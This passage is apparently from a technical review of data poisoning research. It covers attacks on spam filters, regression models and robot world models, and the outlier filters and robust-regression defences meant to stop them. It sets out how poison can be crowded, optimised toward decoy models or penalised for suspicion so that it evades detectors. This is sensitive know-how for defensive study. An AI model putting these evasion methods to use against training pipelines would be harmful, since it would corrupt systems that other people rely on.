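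| Slab | $\lvert (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y) \rvert$ | Distance from that mean along the line joining the two means, up to a constant factor |
| Loss | $\ell(w_0; x, y)$ | Loss under a model $w_0$ trained on the unfiltered data |
| SVD (singular value decomposition) | $\lVert (I - UU^\top)x \rVert$ | Distance from a low-dimensional subspace, spanned by the columns of $U$, that captures 95% of the data's sum of squares |
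| k-NN (k nearest neighbours) | Distance to the fifth nearest point | Isolation |

Each filter imposes the constraint $s(x, y) < \tau_y$ on every poisoned point the attacker places. The L2 filter confines the poison to a ball around the class mean, and the slab filter confines it to a band between two parallel planes. With the hinge loss of an SVM, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$, the loss filter allows everything on one side of a plane. The SVD filter allows a tube around the subspace. These four regions are convex, so the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. The k-NN filter allows any point that is close enough to five others, so its region can be in separate pieces.

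With the constraints added, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_P \; L(V, w^*(P)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_\beta(x, y) < \tau_y \ \text{ for all } (x, y) \in P,$$

$$\beta = B(D \cup P), \qquad w^*(P) \in \arg\min_w L(D \cup P,\, w).$$

Here $V$ is the test set, $\beta$ is what the defender fits (the class means, the model $w_0$, the subspace or the list of neighbours), and $B$ is the fitting procedure. The formula ignores the clean points that a filter discards by mistake. This slightly favours the defender, since a cleverer attacker might try to make the filter discard useful clean points.

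$\beta$ depends on the poison, so when the attacker moves a point, the boundary of the permitted region moves too. Koh and colleagues dealt with this difficulty in two ways, depending on how far a few points can shift the filter.

### Points that make one another look normal

The k-NN filter catches a lone point far from the clean data but misses a tight group of such points, because their nearest neighbours are one another. A group also pulls the SVD filter's subspace towards itself more strongly than a single point does. The loss filter's model lowers its training loss more by fitting a group than by fitting a single point, since fitting one member means fitting them all. Copies of a poisoned point got past the residual filter in the same way in the hand-worked regression example.

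Anomaly detectors of this kind suit independent errors, such as faulty sensor readings, which rarely land in the same place. An attacker can deliberately put several poisoned points in the same place. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

Other countermeasures look more promising, though Koh and colleagues did not test them. Their spam dataset, Enron, has 4,137 training emails, so 3% poison is 124 emails. A k-NN filter with $k$ above 124 would have to include neighbours outside the poisoned group, but they used only $k = 5$. Paudice and colleagues measured distances only to vetted examples, so crowding poisoned points together would not help those points evade their filter. Gulciftci and Gursoy's detector for points with unusually close neighbours would flag the crowding itself.

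Crowding doesn't work against the L2 and slab filters, which depend on the class means. If poison makes up 3% of a class and lies at distance $R$ from the clean mean, it shifts the mean by only $0.03R$. But because these filters hardly move, they are easy to write as constraints. The attacker fixes $\beta$, finds the best poison inside the permitted region, refits $\beta$ and repeats. On Enron, using the clean means throughout instead of refitting reduced the error the attack caused by only a few percentage points. Refitting matters more when the attacker controls more data. With 30% poison on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, refitting increased the damage from 1.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

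### Why two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poison in a few places need not weaken an attack on a two-class SVM or logistic regression. Their result assumes that the permitted region for each class is fixed and convex, and that the victim minimises a regularised training loss. If any set of $n$ permitted points leads the victim to parameters $w^*$, then some set of at most $n$ points at two locations, one per class, leads to exactly the same parameters. The number of copies at each location may be fractional.

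The proof uses the fact that regularisation gives the training loss a single minimum. The point $w^*$ is that minimum exactly when the gradients of the clean data, the poison and the penalty add up to zero there. This condition depends on the poison only through the sum of its gradients, so the attacker can replace one set of poisoned points with any other that has the same sum without changing $w^*$.

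For an SVM, a point beyond its margin has zero gradient and the attacker can drop it. A point inside the margin has gradient $-yx$. If $m$ poisoned points of one class lie inside the margin, their gradients add up to

$$-y(x_1 + \dots + x_m) = -y\,m\,\bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is their average. The average is in the permitted region because the region is convex. It is also inside the margin, because "inside the margin" means on one side of a plane. So $m$ copies of $\bar{x}$ do exactly what the original points did. Points lying precisely on the margin can count for any fraction of their gradient, which turns the average into a weighted one.

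In logistic regression, a point's gradient is $-y\,c(x)\,x$, where the weight $c(x) = 1/(1 + e^{\,y\,w^\top x})$ depends on the point's position. The attacker therefore replaces points with copies of their average, weighted by $c$, and adjusts the number of copies to match the original total gradient. For example, in one dimension with $w = 1$, two points labelled $+1$ at $0$ and $-2$ have $c$ values of 0.50 and 0.88, which sum to 1.38, and their weighted average is $-1.28$. At that average $c$ is 0.78, so $1.38/0.78 \approx 1.77$ copies replace the two points. The attacker never needs more copies than there were points, because $\log c$ is a concave function of the score $w^\top x$.

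The same argument for an SVM with $k$ classes gives $k(k-1)$ locations, or 90 for the ten digits. The theorem assumes that the permitted region is fixed, which isn't quite true in practice because the defender refits the filter after the points have moved. Koh and colleagues expect the refitting to help the attacker, since points that have moved together usually look more normal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

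### Whole numbers of words

In Enron and in IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, each feature counts how often a word appears. The gradient methods produce fractions, which the attacker has to round. Random rounding turns 0.01 into 1 with probability 1% and into 0 otherwise, so the expected count stays the same.

Randomised rounding can change the length of the vector. Enron has 5,116 features, and a point with 0.01 in every one of them has a length of about 0.7. After rounding, it has around 51 ones and a length of about 7, so a point that was inside the L2 ball can end up well outside it. Koh and colleagues therefore constrained the expected squared length after rounding, which is a piecewise linear function of each count and so suits linear programming. Rounding also scatters points that had been together, so they used each rounded point two or three times.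 On Enron, the length constraint increased the error caused by the attack by a few percentage points.

### Three ways to approximate the nested problem

The most direct of the three attacks, which Koh and colleagues call the influence attack, follows the hypergradient given by the implicit formula. After each step it projects the points back into the region that the L2 and slab filters both allow, and it relies on crowding to pass the other three filters. The hinge loss consists of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the hypergradient is a poor guide to where the points should move. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the hinge loss with a smooth curve. Because of the theorem, the attacker moves two points instead of 124, but each step still requires solving a linear system involving the Hessian. The attack took 286 minutes, partly on a graphics processor,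 to reach 17% error on Enron, and was too slow to run on IMDB.

The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, avoids the Hessian by fixing the outcome in advance, as Gradient Cancelling later did for neural networks. The attacker chooses decoy parameters $w_d$, which play the role of $w_{\text{bad}}$, and needs only two distinct points to cancel the gradient there:

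$$\nabla_w L(D, w_d) + n_+ \nabla_w \ell(w_d; x_+, 1) + n_- \nabla_w \ell(w_d; x_-, -1) = 0.$$

$L$ includes the regularisation penalty, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of copies. An exact solution may not exist, so the attacker makes the left-hand side as short as possible. For an SVM with a given split between $n_+$ and $n_-$, this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Koh and colleagues tried seven splits for each decoy. The attack reached 17% error on Enron in 27 seconds without a graphics processor.

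A useful decoy does badly on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well, because otherwise 3% poison could not outweigh the other examples. To find candidates, Koh and colleagues took test examples that the clean model fitted poorly, flipped their labels, added several copies to the clean data and trained on the result. They varied the number of copies and the cut-off for "poorly", which gave 99 candidates on Enron, and they kept 48. An attack that aimed for a decoy it could not reach sometimes did more damage than one that reached a less harmful decoy.

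Decoys also help the attacker evade the loss filter. If the attack works, the victim's model will be close to $w_d$, so the attacker can require every poisoned point to have a low loss under $w_d$. A defender who expects poison to fit the trained model badly will then find nothing unusual. However, the method requires a convex problem, and the search over splits grows exponentially with the number of classes. The procedure for finding decoys also ignores the filters, so it may propose models that no permitted poison can produce.

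The min-max attack changes the attacker's goal instead. If test and training data come from the same source, then, up to a scaling factor,

$$L(V, w) \approx L(D, w) \le L(D, w) + L(P, w).$$

The attacker maximises the same right-hand side that the victim minimises. If the loss is convex, the attacker can swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. The attacker then repeatedly finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current parameters, adds it to the poisoned points and takes one training step.

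The weakness is that the combined loss can be high because the victim fits the poison badly, even if it still classifies clean data well. An earlier version by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had this problem, and the loss filter limited it to 10.0% error on Enron. The new version allows only points that have a low loss under a decoy, which pushes the model towards the decoy and gets the poison past the filter. Unlike the other two attacks, it handles many classes easily, but it can't cause errors on a few chosen inputs, because it uses training error as a substitute for test error.

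| Attack | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | Enron error | IMDB error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 286 minutes | 18.3% | too slow to run |
| KKT | 27 seconds | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 28 minutes | 23.7% | 29.2% |

These figures are for 3% poison and filters fixed on the clean data during the attack. The influence attack, which follows the nested problem most closely, was the slowest and weakest. Its advantage over older gradient attacks came from other features, not the nesting. When Koh and colleagues ran it with spread-out points, an unsmoothed hinge loss and no constraint on length after rounding, it still projected its points into the permitted region but never raised Enron's error above 10%.

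### How the damage varied between datasets

The next table gives the strongest result on each two-class dataset with 3% poison, under the filter that worked best for the defender. The Dogfish dataset consists of features that a neural network extracted from photographs of dogs and fish.

| Data | Training examples | Features | Error, clean | Error, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
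| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

On all ten MNIST digits, the min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

Older attacks did much worse against the same filters. Koh and colleagues tested the gradient attack, the original min-max attack and an attack that flips the labels of real emails. Label flipping added only two percentage points to the error on Enron, even when the defender used only the L2 filter. Koh and colleagues call the earlier methods ineffective, which is a little harsh because these methods could raise a spam filter's error to around 10%, but the new attacks did about three times the damage.

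Some filters were much more useful than others. Without the L2 filter, the attacker could place points arbitrarily far away and change the model at will. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. Removing the SVD and k-NN filters made no difference.

Why does Enron suffer so much more than MNIST? Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, explain much of the difference with a short argument. The victim chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together. That total cannot exceed the total for the clean model $w_c$ on the same data. Writing $\bar{L}$ for the average loss and $\epsilon$ for the ratio of poisoned to clean points, this gives

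$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; \bar{L}(D, w_c) + \epsilon \cdot \max_{(x,y) \in \Phi} \ell(w_c; x, y).$$

The attacker can therefore do little damage if the clean model separates the classes by a wide margin and no permitted point has a very large loss under it. Filters help by shrinking $\Phi$, the set of permitted points.

Suya and colleagues divided the gap between the class means by the width of the permitted region, measuring both along the direction the clean model uses to separate the classes. Without filters, this ratio was 0.23 for the MNIST digits 1 and 7 and 0.01 for the Enron emails. With 3% poison, the best of the attacks they tried raised an SVM's error by 2.4 percentage points on the digits and 31.9 on Enron. Much of MNIST's resistance therefore seems to come from the data rather than the filters. Low error on clean data doesn't guarantee safety, because when they removed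 the emails nearest the decision boundary, Enron's clean error dropped to 0.2% but poisoning still added 33.1 points.

They also found that poisoning raised the error on Enron to 28.8% with both the L2 and slab filters in place, compared with 34.8% without them. The filters increased the ratio from 0.01 to 0.11 but prevented only about a fifth of the damage.

### What the attacker needs, and who isn't looking

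Koh and colleagues let the attacker use the test set to choose the poison, the step size in the influence attack and the decoy in the KKT attack. They defend this as a worst case, and point out that an attacker with particular targets knows which inputs matter. The assumption is harder to justify when the attacker wants to cause general damage, and error might be lower on emails the attacker had never seen.

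The attacks were also tested when the attacker was wrong about the victim's training. In one test the victim made a single pass through the data instead of training to convergence, and in another it used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. All three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage. An attacker can constrain distances from the class means without knowing the victim's model, but passing the loss filter requires a good prediction of that model.

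Everything so far concerns linear models, where training has one solution that the attacker can compute. Koh and colleagues leave open whether their attacks would work on neural networks, where the outcome of training varies. Linear models are still common in practice, often trained on features from a neural network. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from several networks. Poisoning did less damage when the features came from deeper networks that had trained for longer.

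No one reads the data in these experiments. A reader might notice a poisoned email, because its word counts may not correspond to any grammatical sentence and its label may be plainly wrong. With 124 poisoned emails among 4,261, a person who read 100 at random would see about three of them, and finding one strange email would be a reason to search for others like it. Koh and colleagues assume there is too much data for people to inspect, which is reasonable for 25,000 film reviews that arrive every day but less reasonable for a fixed set of 4,000 emails.

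### Does regularisation help the defender?

Koh and colleagues found that strong regularisation can help the attacker, even though it limits how far a few points can move the model. They designed their Enron attacks for a regularisation strength of 0.09, then tested them on victims using strengths from 0.009 to 0.9. Against the L2 filter, the error generally rose as the victim regularised more strongly. Their explanation is that a heavily regularised model can't fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well. At the weakest setting, 0.009, the influence attack caused less than 10% error, but the min-max attack still caused 22%.

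Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They argue that earlier studies made regularisation look weak by holding its strength constant, when a real developer would tune it. In their version the defender has a small set of trusted validation examples $V$ and picks the strength $\lambda$ that gives the lowest loss on it, while the attacker, who also knows $V$, picks the poison that gives the highest:

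$$\min_\lambda \max_P \; L(V, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D \cup P,\, \lambda,\, w).$$

They tested logistic regression on three pairs of image classes, with 512 training examples, 171 trusted ones and up to 85 poisoned ones. When the defender tuned $\lambda$ on clean data and then kept it fixed, the error rose steeply with the amount of poison. A very large fixed $\lambda$ kept the error nearly flat but made the model noticeably worse when there was no attack. Choosing $\lambda$ on the trusted examples avoided most of both problems. The chosen $\lambda$ increased with the amount of poison, and the error rose only moderately. A small neural network gave similar results.

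*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study, with 5,000 training examples and up to 35% poison. It found the same benefit with a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters. More trusted data did not always help, because the attacker used it too.

In Koh and colleagues' work, the L2 filter doesn't depend on the model, so it made the same decisions about the same poison at every regularisation strength, and only the model trained afterwards changed. The loss filter does depend on the model, and stronger regularisation sometimes made it better at catching the poison. The 2023 paper also describes this result as a sign that regularisation can make outlier detectors less effective, which isn't quite accurate.

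Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that a direct comparison isn't possible because the threat models differ. Koh and colleagues' defender has filters but no trusted data, and their attacker prepares the poison for one regularisation strength without adapting it to others. In the two later papers, the defender has trusted data but no filter, and the attacker optimises the poison again for each setting, limited only by the range of valid feature values. Such poison can lie far from the clean data, where limiting the influence of individual points should help most.

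Whether the poison makes the parameters larger or smaller may also matter. In the one-parameter regression example, a poisoned point at $(10, 0)$ lowers the slope from 1 towards 0, and a penalty on large slopes lowers it further. A point at $(10, 30)$ would raise the slope to 2, and the right penalty would bring it back to 1. The 2023 experiments resemble the second case, since the poison made the parameters larger when there was no penalty. Koh and colleagues don't report the size of the parameters in their poisoned models, so whether Enron resembles the first case is a guess. Finding out whether tuning would have protected the spam classifier would take an experiment in which the defender has both the filters and a trusted validation set, and the attacker prepares for both. None of the three papers reports such an experiment.

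## Attacks that trade damage against the risk of detection

Koh and colleagues wrote each filter into the attacker's problem as a hard limit, which requires the attacker to have a good idea of the filters the defender might use. An attacker without that knowledge can instead add to the objective a penalty for looking suspicious, so that the optimisation balances damage against suspicion. Two papers from 2026 do this, one for regression models and one for simulated robots that learn a model of their surroundings.

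### Putting a price on suspicion

In their 2026 paper on regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the attacker this problem:

$$\max_{P \in \Phi} \; \alpha\, L(V, w^*) - (1-\alpha)\, R(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D \cup P,\, w).$$

$R$ is the risk of detection and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ only damage counts, and lower values give more weight to concealment. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

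An obvious choice for $R$ is the poison's loss under the clean model. That is lowest when every poisoned point lies exactly on the clean regression line, where it does no harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues multiply two losses instead:

$$R(P) = L(P, w_+)\; L(P, w_-).$$

Here $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the clean line moved up and down by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the clean residuals. For a single point at distance $d$ from the clean line, this gives $R = \tfrac14 (d^2 - \sigma^2)^2$. The risk is $\sigma^4/4$ on the line, falls to zero at a distance of $\sigma$, and rises steeply beyond that. A point at distance $\sigma$ doesn't stand out, because about a third of clean points lie further away if the noise is normal. The attacker can therefore keep pulling on the fitted line with points at this distance while $R$ stays at zero.

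With several poison points, each loss is an average, so $R$ is zero only if all the points lie on the same shifted line. Splitting them evenly between the two lines gives $R = \sigma^4$, which is worse than leaving them all on the clean line. The formula therefore favours poison that pulls in one direction and doesn't look much like noise. Clean residuals spread over many values on both sides, while zero-risk poison forms a thin stripe, which none of the defences in the paper tests for.

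The risk and the validation error have very different scales. With $\sigma = 1$, a point 10 units from the line has a risk of about 2,450, while the validation error may be close to 1. In a synthetic test without rescaling, the poison jumped from far outliers at $\alpha = 1$ to ordinary-looking points at $\alpha = 0.6$. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, who optimise the poison in batches, divide the risk by its largest value in a run at $\alpha = 1$, and the validation error by its value after the previous batch. The poison then moves gradually towards the clean data as $\alpha$ falls. They compute the hypergradient by differentiating through the training steps.

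### How much harm ordinary-looking points can do

For least-squares regression without a penalty on the parameters, which is the linear model in these experiments, we can work out a limit on the damage. Let $p$ be the poisoned share of the training data, and $g(x)$ the change in the prediction at $x$ compared with a line fitted to the clean part. At the trained solution, scaling $g$ up or down slightly cannot lower the training loss. That condition reads

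$$(1-p)\,\underset{\text{clean}}{\text{mean}}\; g^2 \;=\; p\,\underset{\text{poison}}{\text{mean}}\; g\,(d - g),$$

where $d$ is now a poisoned point's signed distance from the clean line. The product $g(d-g)$ is never more than $d^2/4$. If no poisoned point lies further than $r$ from the clean line, then

$$\text{added squared error on clean data} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{r^2}{4}.$$

The one-parameter example reaches this limit exactly. Its 25 points at $(2, 0)$ make up a fifth of the data and lie 2 units from the clean line, so the limit is $0.25 \times 4/4 = 0.25$, which is the error they caused.

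For poison at a distance of $\sigma$, the limit is 2% of the clean squared error when 7.5% of the data are poisoned, 6% when 20% are, and 20% when 45% are. Tripling the distance multiplies these figures by nine. A well-hidden attack on linear regression therefore needs a lot of poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider that much poison realistic for data from industrial sensors, because a few suppliers make most of the devices and an attacker who can compromise one can often compromise many more with little extra effort.

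### TRIM, Huber regression and Sever

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) proposed a defence called TRIM. It fits a model to a random subset of the data, keeps the points with the smallest residuals, refits the model to those, and repeats until the loss stops changing. The defender must specify how many points to keep. Jagielski and colleagues argue that any poison that survives must lie close to the legitimate points and so contributes little. That is true of each point, but the limit above grows with the number of points.

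They also prove a guarantee that holds however the attacker made the poison. If there is one poisoned point for every four clean ones, the best solution to TRIM's problem has a squared error at most a third higher than the clean model's loss on some subset containing three quarters of the clean data. The guarantee does not cover the remaining quarter, and TRIM may stop at a local solution instead of the best one.

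*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) showed that the error after applying TRIM depends heavily on how many points the defender discards. The error rose both when the defender discarded too few points, which left poison in the data, and when they discarded too many, which removed useful clean data.

Huber regression keeps every point but limits each one's influence on the fitted line. The loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so a point's influence stops growing once its residual passes a threshold. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) points out that this fails when the poisoned points have a lower loss than the clean data under the trained model.

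Their own method, Sever, is the gradient-based filter that Lu and colleagues tested against Gradient Cancelling. It works because poisoned points can shift the parameters much only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. After each round of removals, Sever retrains the model and checks the gradients again. If the clean gradients have limited variance in every direction, the guaranteed error depends on that variance and the poisoned fraction, but not on the number of parameters. On the Enron emails with 1% poison, Sever kept the error to 7.4%, while other defences left it between 13.4% and 20.5%.

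The one-parameter example shows how a defence can make things worse. In the table, the clean data are again 100 points at $(1, 1)$, so the right slope is 1. TRIM and Sever each discard 40% of the points, and the Huber threshold is 0.5.

| Poison | Share of data | No defence | TRIM | Huber | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points at (2, 0) | 20% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 60 points at (2, 0) | 37.5% | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

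With 60 poisoned points, the clean points have larger residuals than the poisoned ones (0.71 against 0.59), as they did with twenty points at $(10, 0)$, so TRIM discards 64 clean points and no poisoned ones. Huber regression limits the influence of both clean and poisoned points, and in this case it reduces the influence of the clean points more.

Sever succeeds in both rows because the gradients of the clean and poisoned points must cancel at the fitted slope, so each point in the smaller group has a larger gradient. But the clean points in this example are all identical. Real clean points scatter around the line, which makes their gradients vary, so poison one standard deviation away may not stand out.

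TRIM starts to fail when poisoned and clean points have equal residuals, which takes 50 poisoned points at $x = 2$. In the doctoral thesis *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, which contains an earlier form of the stealthy attack, Carnerero Cano (2024) defines a model's "poisonability" as the number of points needed to equalise the average errors.

### Results by fraction of poison

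Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked linear models trained on four datasets: interest rates on loans (3,361 training examples), heart disease (1,599), Boston house prices (253) and household energy use (9,868). They also attacked small neural networks, with two hidden layers, on the loan and heart data. They replaced clean points with poisoned ones in steps of 7.5% of the training set, up to 45%. Even their smallest attack used more than twice the 3% of poisoned data that was enough to wreck the spam filter Koh and colleagues attacked.

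They report a "defence gain", the percentage by which a defence reduces the test error of the poisoned model. A negative gain means the victim would have done better with no defence. In the second row of the table above, TRIM raises the squared error on clean points from 0.50 to 0.76, a gain of −52%.

Without a defence, the test error rose with $\alpha$, so concealment did cost the attacker some damage. With defences, the results depended heavily on the amount of poison:

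- **Below about 15%.** Even at $\alpha = 1$, where the attacker makes no effort to hide, some defences helped only in this range and increased the error at every higher fraction.
- **Around 24%.** In a synthetic example with one input feature, TRIM began to miss poisoned points although the defender had told it exactly how many there were.
- **Higher fractions.** In most of the tests on real data, TRIM and Sever did well with little poison and worse with a lot.

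At $\alpha = 0.1$, the stealthiest setting, most defences had a negative gain. Huber regression did poorly at every $\alpha$ on all the datasets except household energy use. The neural networks had larger errors than the linear models, and the defences helped them less on the loan data.

These results are weaker evidence of concealment than they look. The defences that need a preset number of rejections discarded 40% of the training points regardless of how many were poisoned. With 7.5% poison, even a perfect detector forced to discard 40% would throw away more than a third of the clean data. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the attack does relatively little damage, so the loss of clean data could account for much of the negative gain. Müller and colleagues' result for TRIM supports this explanation. Defence gain also doesn't measure how many poisoned points a defence caught or its false positive rate,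 and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues don't report either figure.

### BayesClean

Their own defence, BayesClean, doesn't ask for the number of poisoned points. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a variance as well as a value:

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \hat\beta^{-1} + x^\top \Sigma\, x.$$

The first term is the noise, estimated from the data, and the second is the remaining uncertainty about the parameters, whose covariance is $\Sigma$. BayesClean accepts points close to the prediction, flags those further out for inspection and rejects the furthest. Poison that disagrees with the clean data increases the noise estimate, which widens the accepted band. Clean points are then less likely to fall outside it, but more poison can also get in.

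In the synthetic example, BayesClean still filtered out the poison at poisoning levels of 24% and 30%. On the real datasets, it was about as good as the other defences against small, aggressive attacks. It was better than most once poisoning exceeded roughly 20% to 30%, including when the attacker aimed for stealth. On neural networks it was competitive in most cases, but the defences still often left the victim worse off.

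DUTI, an older method that uses a small trusted dataset to find harmful training points, also did well except on the Boston house price data. It had only 8 trusted examples there, too few to determine a linear model with 13 features.

BayesClean's strictness is set in advance. In the experiments, it discarded every point more than half a standard deviation from the prediction, including those it would normally flag for inspection. If the residuals are normal, only 38% of clean points lie within that distance. The rule as printed in the paper compares the absolute values of labels and predictions, which doesn't quite give an interval around the prediction, so the share in practice may differ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack on BayesClean.

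### Poisoning what a robot imagines

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attack a more complicated learner, a world model, which predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Their main victim, TD-MPC2, plans by simulating 512 candidate action sequences three steps ahead and carrying out the first action of the best one. It was first trained on a million clean transitions, each recording a state, an action and the state that followed. The developer then fine-tunes it on 5,000 new transitions, and the attacker can change the recorded next state in 10% of them.

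The data determine the world model, and the world model determines the behaviour, so the full attack has two learning problems inside it. Hu and colleagues split it into two stages. In the first, the attacker ignores the data and looks for a harmful world model. Let $\psi$ be its parameters and $\theta$ those of the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Let $J_{\text{real}}(\theta)$ be the total reward the policy earns in the real environment and $J_\psi(\theta)$ what it would earn if the world model were correct. The problem is

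$$\min_\psi \; J_{\text{real}}(\theta^*(\psi)) + c\,S(\psi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\psi) \in \arg\max_\theta J_\psi(\theta).$$

$S(\psi)$ is the stealth penalty, the average squared gap between the model's predictions and what really happens next, and $c$ is its weight.

An ordinary hypergradient would require the derivative of $\theta^*$ with respect to $\psi$, and with it second derivatives. Hu and colleagues avoid this with a published first-order method called BOME. It treats $\theta$ as a free variable and measures how far it is from optimal in the imagined world:

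$$q(\psi, \theta) = \max_{\theta'} J_\psi(\theta') - J_\psi(\theta).$$

To estimate the maximum, the attacker trains a copy of the policy for 30 steps. If $f$ is the outer objective with $\theta$ in place of $\theta^*(\psi)$, each update moves $\psi$ and $\theta$ together in the direction

$$-(\nabla f + m \nabla q), \qquad m = \max\!\left(0,\; \tfrac12 - \frac{\nabla f \cdot \nabla q}{\lVert \nabla q \rVert^2}\right).$$

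The multiplier $m$ is just large enough for the step to reduce $q$ at a set rate. Reducing $f$ makes the policy worse in reality, while reducing $q$ makes it look better in the imagined world, so the search finds a bad policy together with a world model in which that policy looks good. The method also requires calculating how imagined reward changes with the world model, and Hu and colleagues derive a formula for this that resembles the standard policy gradient.

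In the second stage, the attacker picks the transitions that are least consistent with the harmful model and changes their recorded next states so that the fine-tuning gradient points towards that model. A further penalty keeps each change about as large as the clean model's prediction error. A higher weight on this penalty makes the attack stealthier, whereas a higher $\alpha$ in the regression paper makes it less stealthy.

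### Small losses at the stealthy settings

Hu and colleagues ran tests on twelve tasks involving simulated walking bodies, a muscle-driven hand and robot arms. The table gives the average return, or total reward, on five of them. In the "random target" condition, the attacker uses random changes to the true next states instead of the optimised model from the first stage. In the "overwritten" condition, the attacker installs the harmful model directly.

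| Task | Clean | Poisoned | Random target | Overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 775 | 826 | 307 |
| Dog running | 637 | 478 | 607 | 270 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 806 | 830 | 389 |
| Robot arm, push | 1,784 | 1,641 | 1,476 | 1,464 |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 | 1,479 | 1,711 | 1,555 |

With settings chosen for stealth, poisoning lowered the return by 4% to 25% across all twelve tasks. When Hu and colleagues reduced the stealth weight from 0.99 to 0.9 for the walking humanoid, the return fell to 521 in a smaller test, and to 242 with 30% of transitions altered.

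The first stage usually made the attack stronger. On the push task, however, the random target did more damage than the optimised one, with nearly the same average deviation in the data. On the cube-stacking task, the two were about equal.

The attack also worked, to a lesser extent, in two preliminary tests. In one, it cut the success rate of a different world model, DINO-WM, from 92% to 77% on a pushing task. In the other, poison prepared on a single-task model lowered returns for a victim trained on many tasks, though the stealth weight was low and the results varied widely between episodes.

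### Which detectors failed

Hu and colleagues' main detector, CUSUM, goes through the recorded states in order and compares each next state with a clean reference model's prediction. It subtracts the normal error from the prediction error and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it would go negative. It flags a trajectory if the total passes a threshold set on clean data. In the table, AUC is the probability that a poisoned trajectory scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

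| Task | Stealth weight | AUC | Poisoned trajectories caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The humanoid rates come from only ten clean and ten poisoned trajectories, but the push results are clearer. The detector and the nested structure of the attack stayed the same while the stealth weight changed, so the stealth penalty explains the loss of detection.

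Hu and colleagues also tried a version of TRIM that discards the 20% of transitions furthest from the reference model's predictions. The humanoid's return was 521 without TRIM and 183 with it. They suspect that TRIM removed clean transitions and kept the poison. But even if it kept all the poison, the poisoned share would only have risen from 10% to 12.5%, and a 30% share without TRIM did less damage than the 10% share with it. Losing the clean transitions that are hardest to predict may therefore have also done harm, although returns varied so much between episodes that the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

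Finally, a two-dimensional plot of the 500 altered states showed them overlapping with the true ones. This is weak evidence that the poison is hard to detect, because the states have 512 dimensions and the poison could stand out in any of the others.

### Would a defender measure the same thing?

In the regression paper, the attacker's risk depends on distance from the clean line, while TRIM, Huber regression and Sever work from a line that the poison has already moved. Their failures therefore reflect both the stealth term and the poison's effect on the victim's model, and the latter comes from the nesting of the two optimisation problems. The failures at $\alpha = 1$, where the stealth term has no weight, can't be due to that term.

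A defender who knew the clean line could measure the same distances as the attacker and still find no single point suspicious. The mean residual might reveal the attack, though not which points were poisoned. If 7.5% of the loan data lay one standard deviation above the line, the mean residual over all 3,361 points would be $0.075\sigma$, more than four times its standard error of $0.017\sigma$. But the defender would need enough trusted data to locate the line precisely, and an attacker could hide the shift in the mean by placing different batches on opposite sides of the line.

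The defender in the world-model paper has a clean reference model. The second-stage penalty limits how far the attacker moves a recorded state from the true state, whereas the detector measures how far the recorded state is from the reference model's prediction. The two distances can differ considerably. If the prediction and the recorded state are each $e$ away from the true state, they can be anywhere from 0 to $2e$ apart.

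The paper's main measure of stealth also averages the deviation over all 5,000 transitions, including the 90% that the attack leaves unchanged. For the running cheetah, that average rose from 0.028 to 0.034. If the altered 10% account for the whole increase, their average deviation rose by about 0.06, or twice the normal level, so a defender who checks individual transitions might detect many of the altered ones.

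After deployment, a defender could compare the model's predictions with what happens. On the push task, the relative prediction error rose from 0.080 to 0.171. Hu and colleagues don't claim that the poisoned models are indistinguishable from clean ones, but note that this check comes too late to prevent the first failures.

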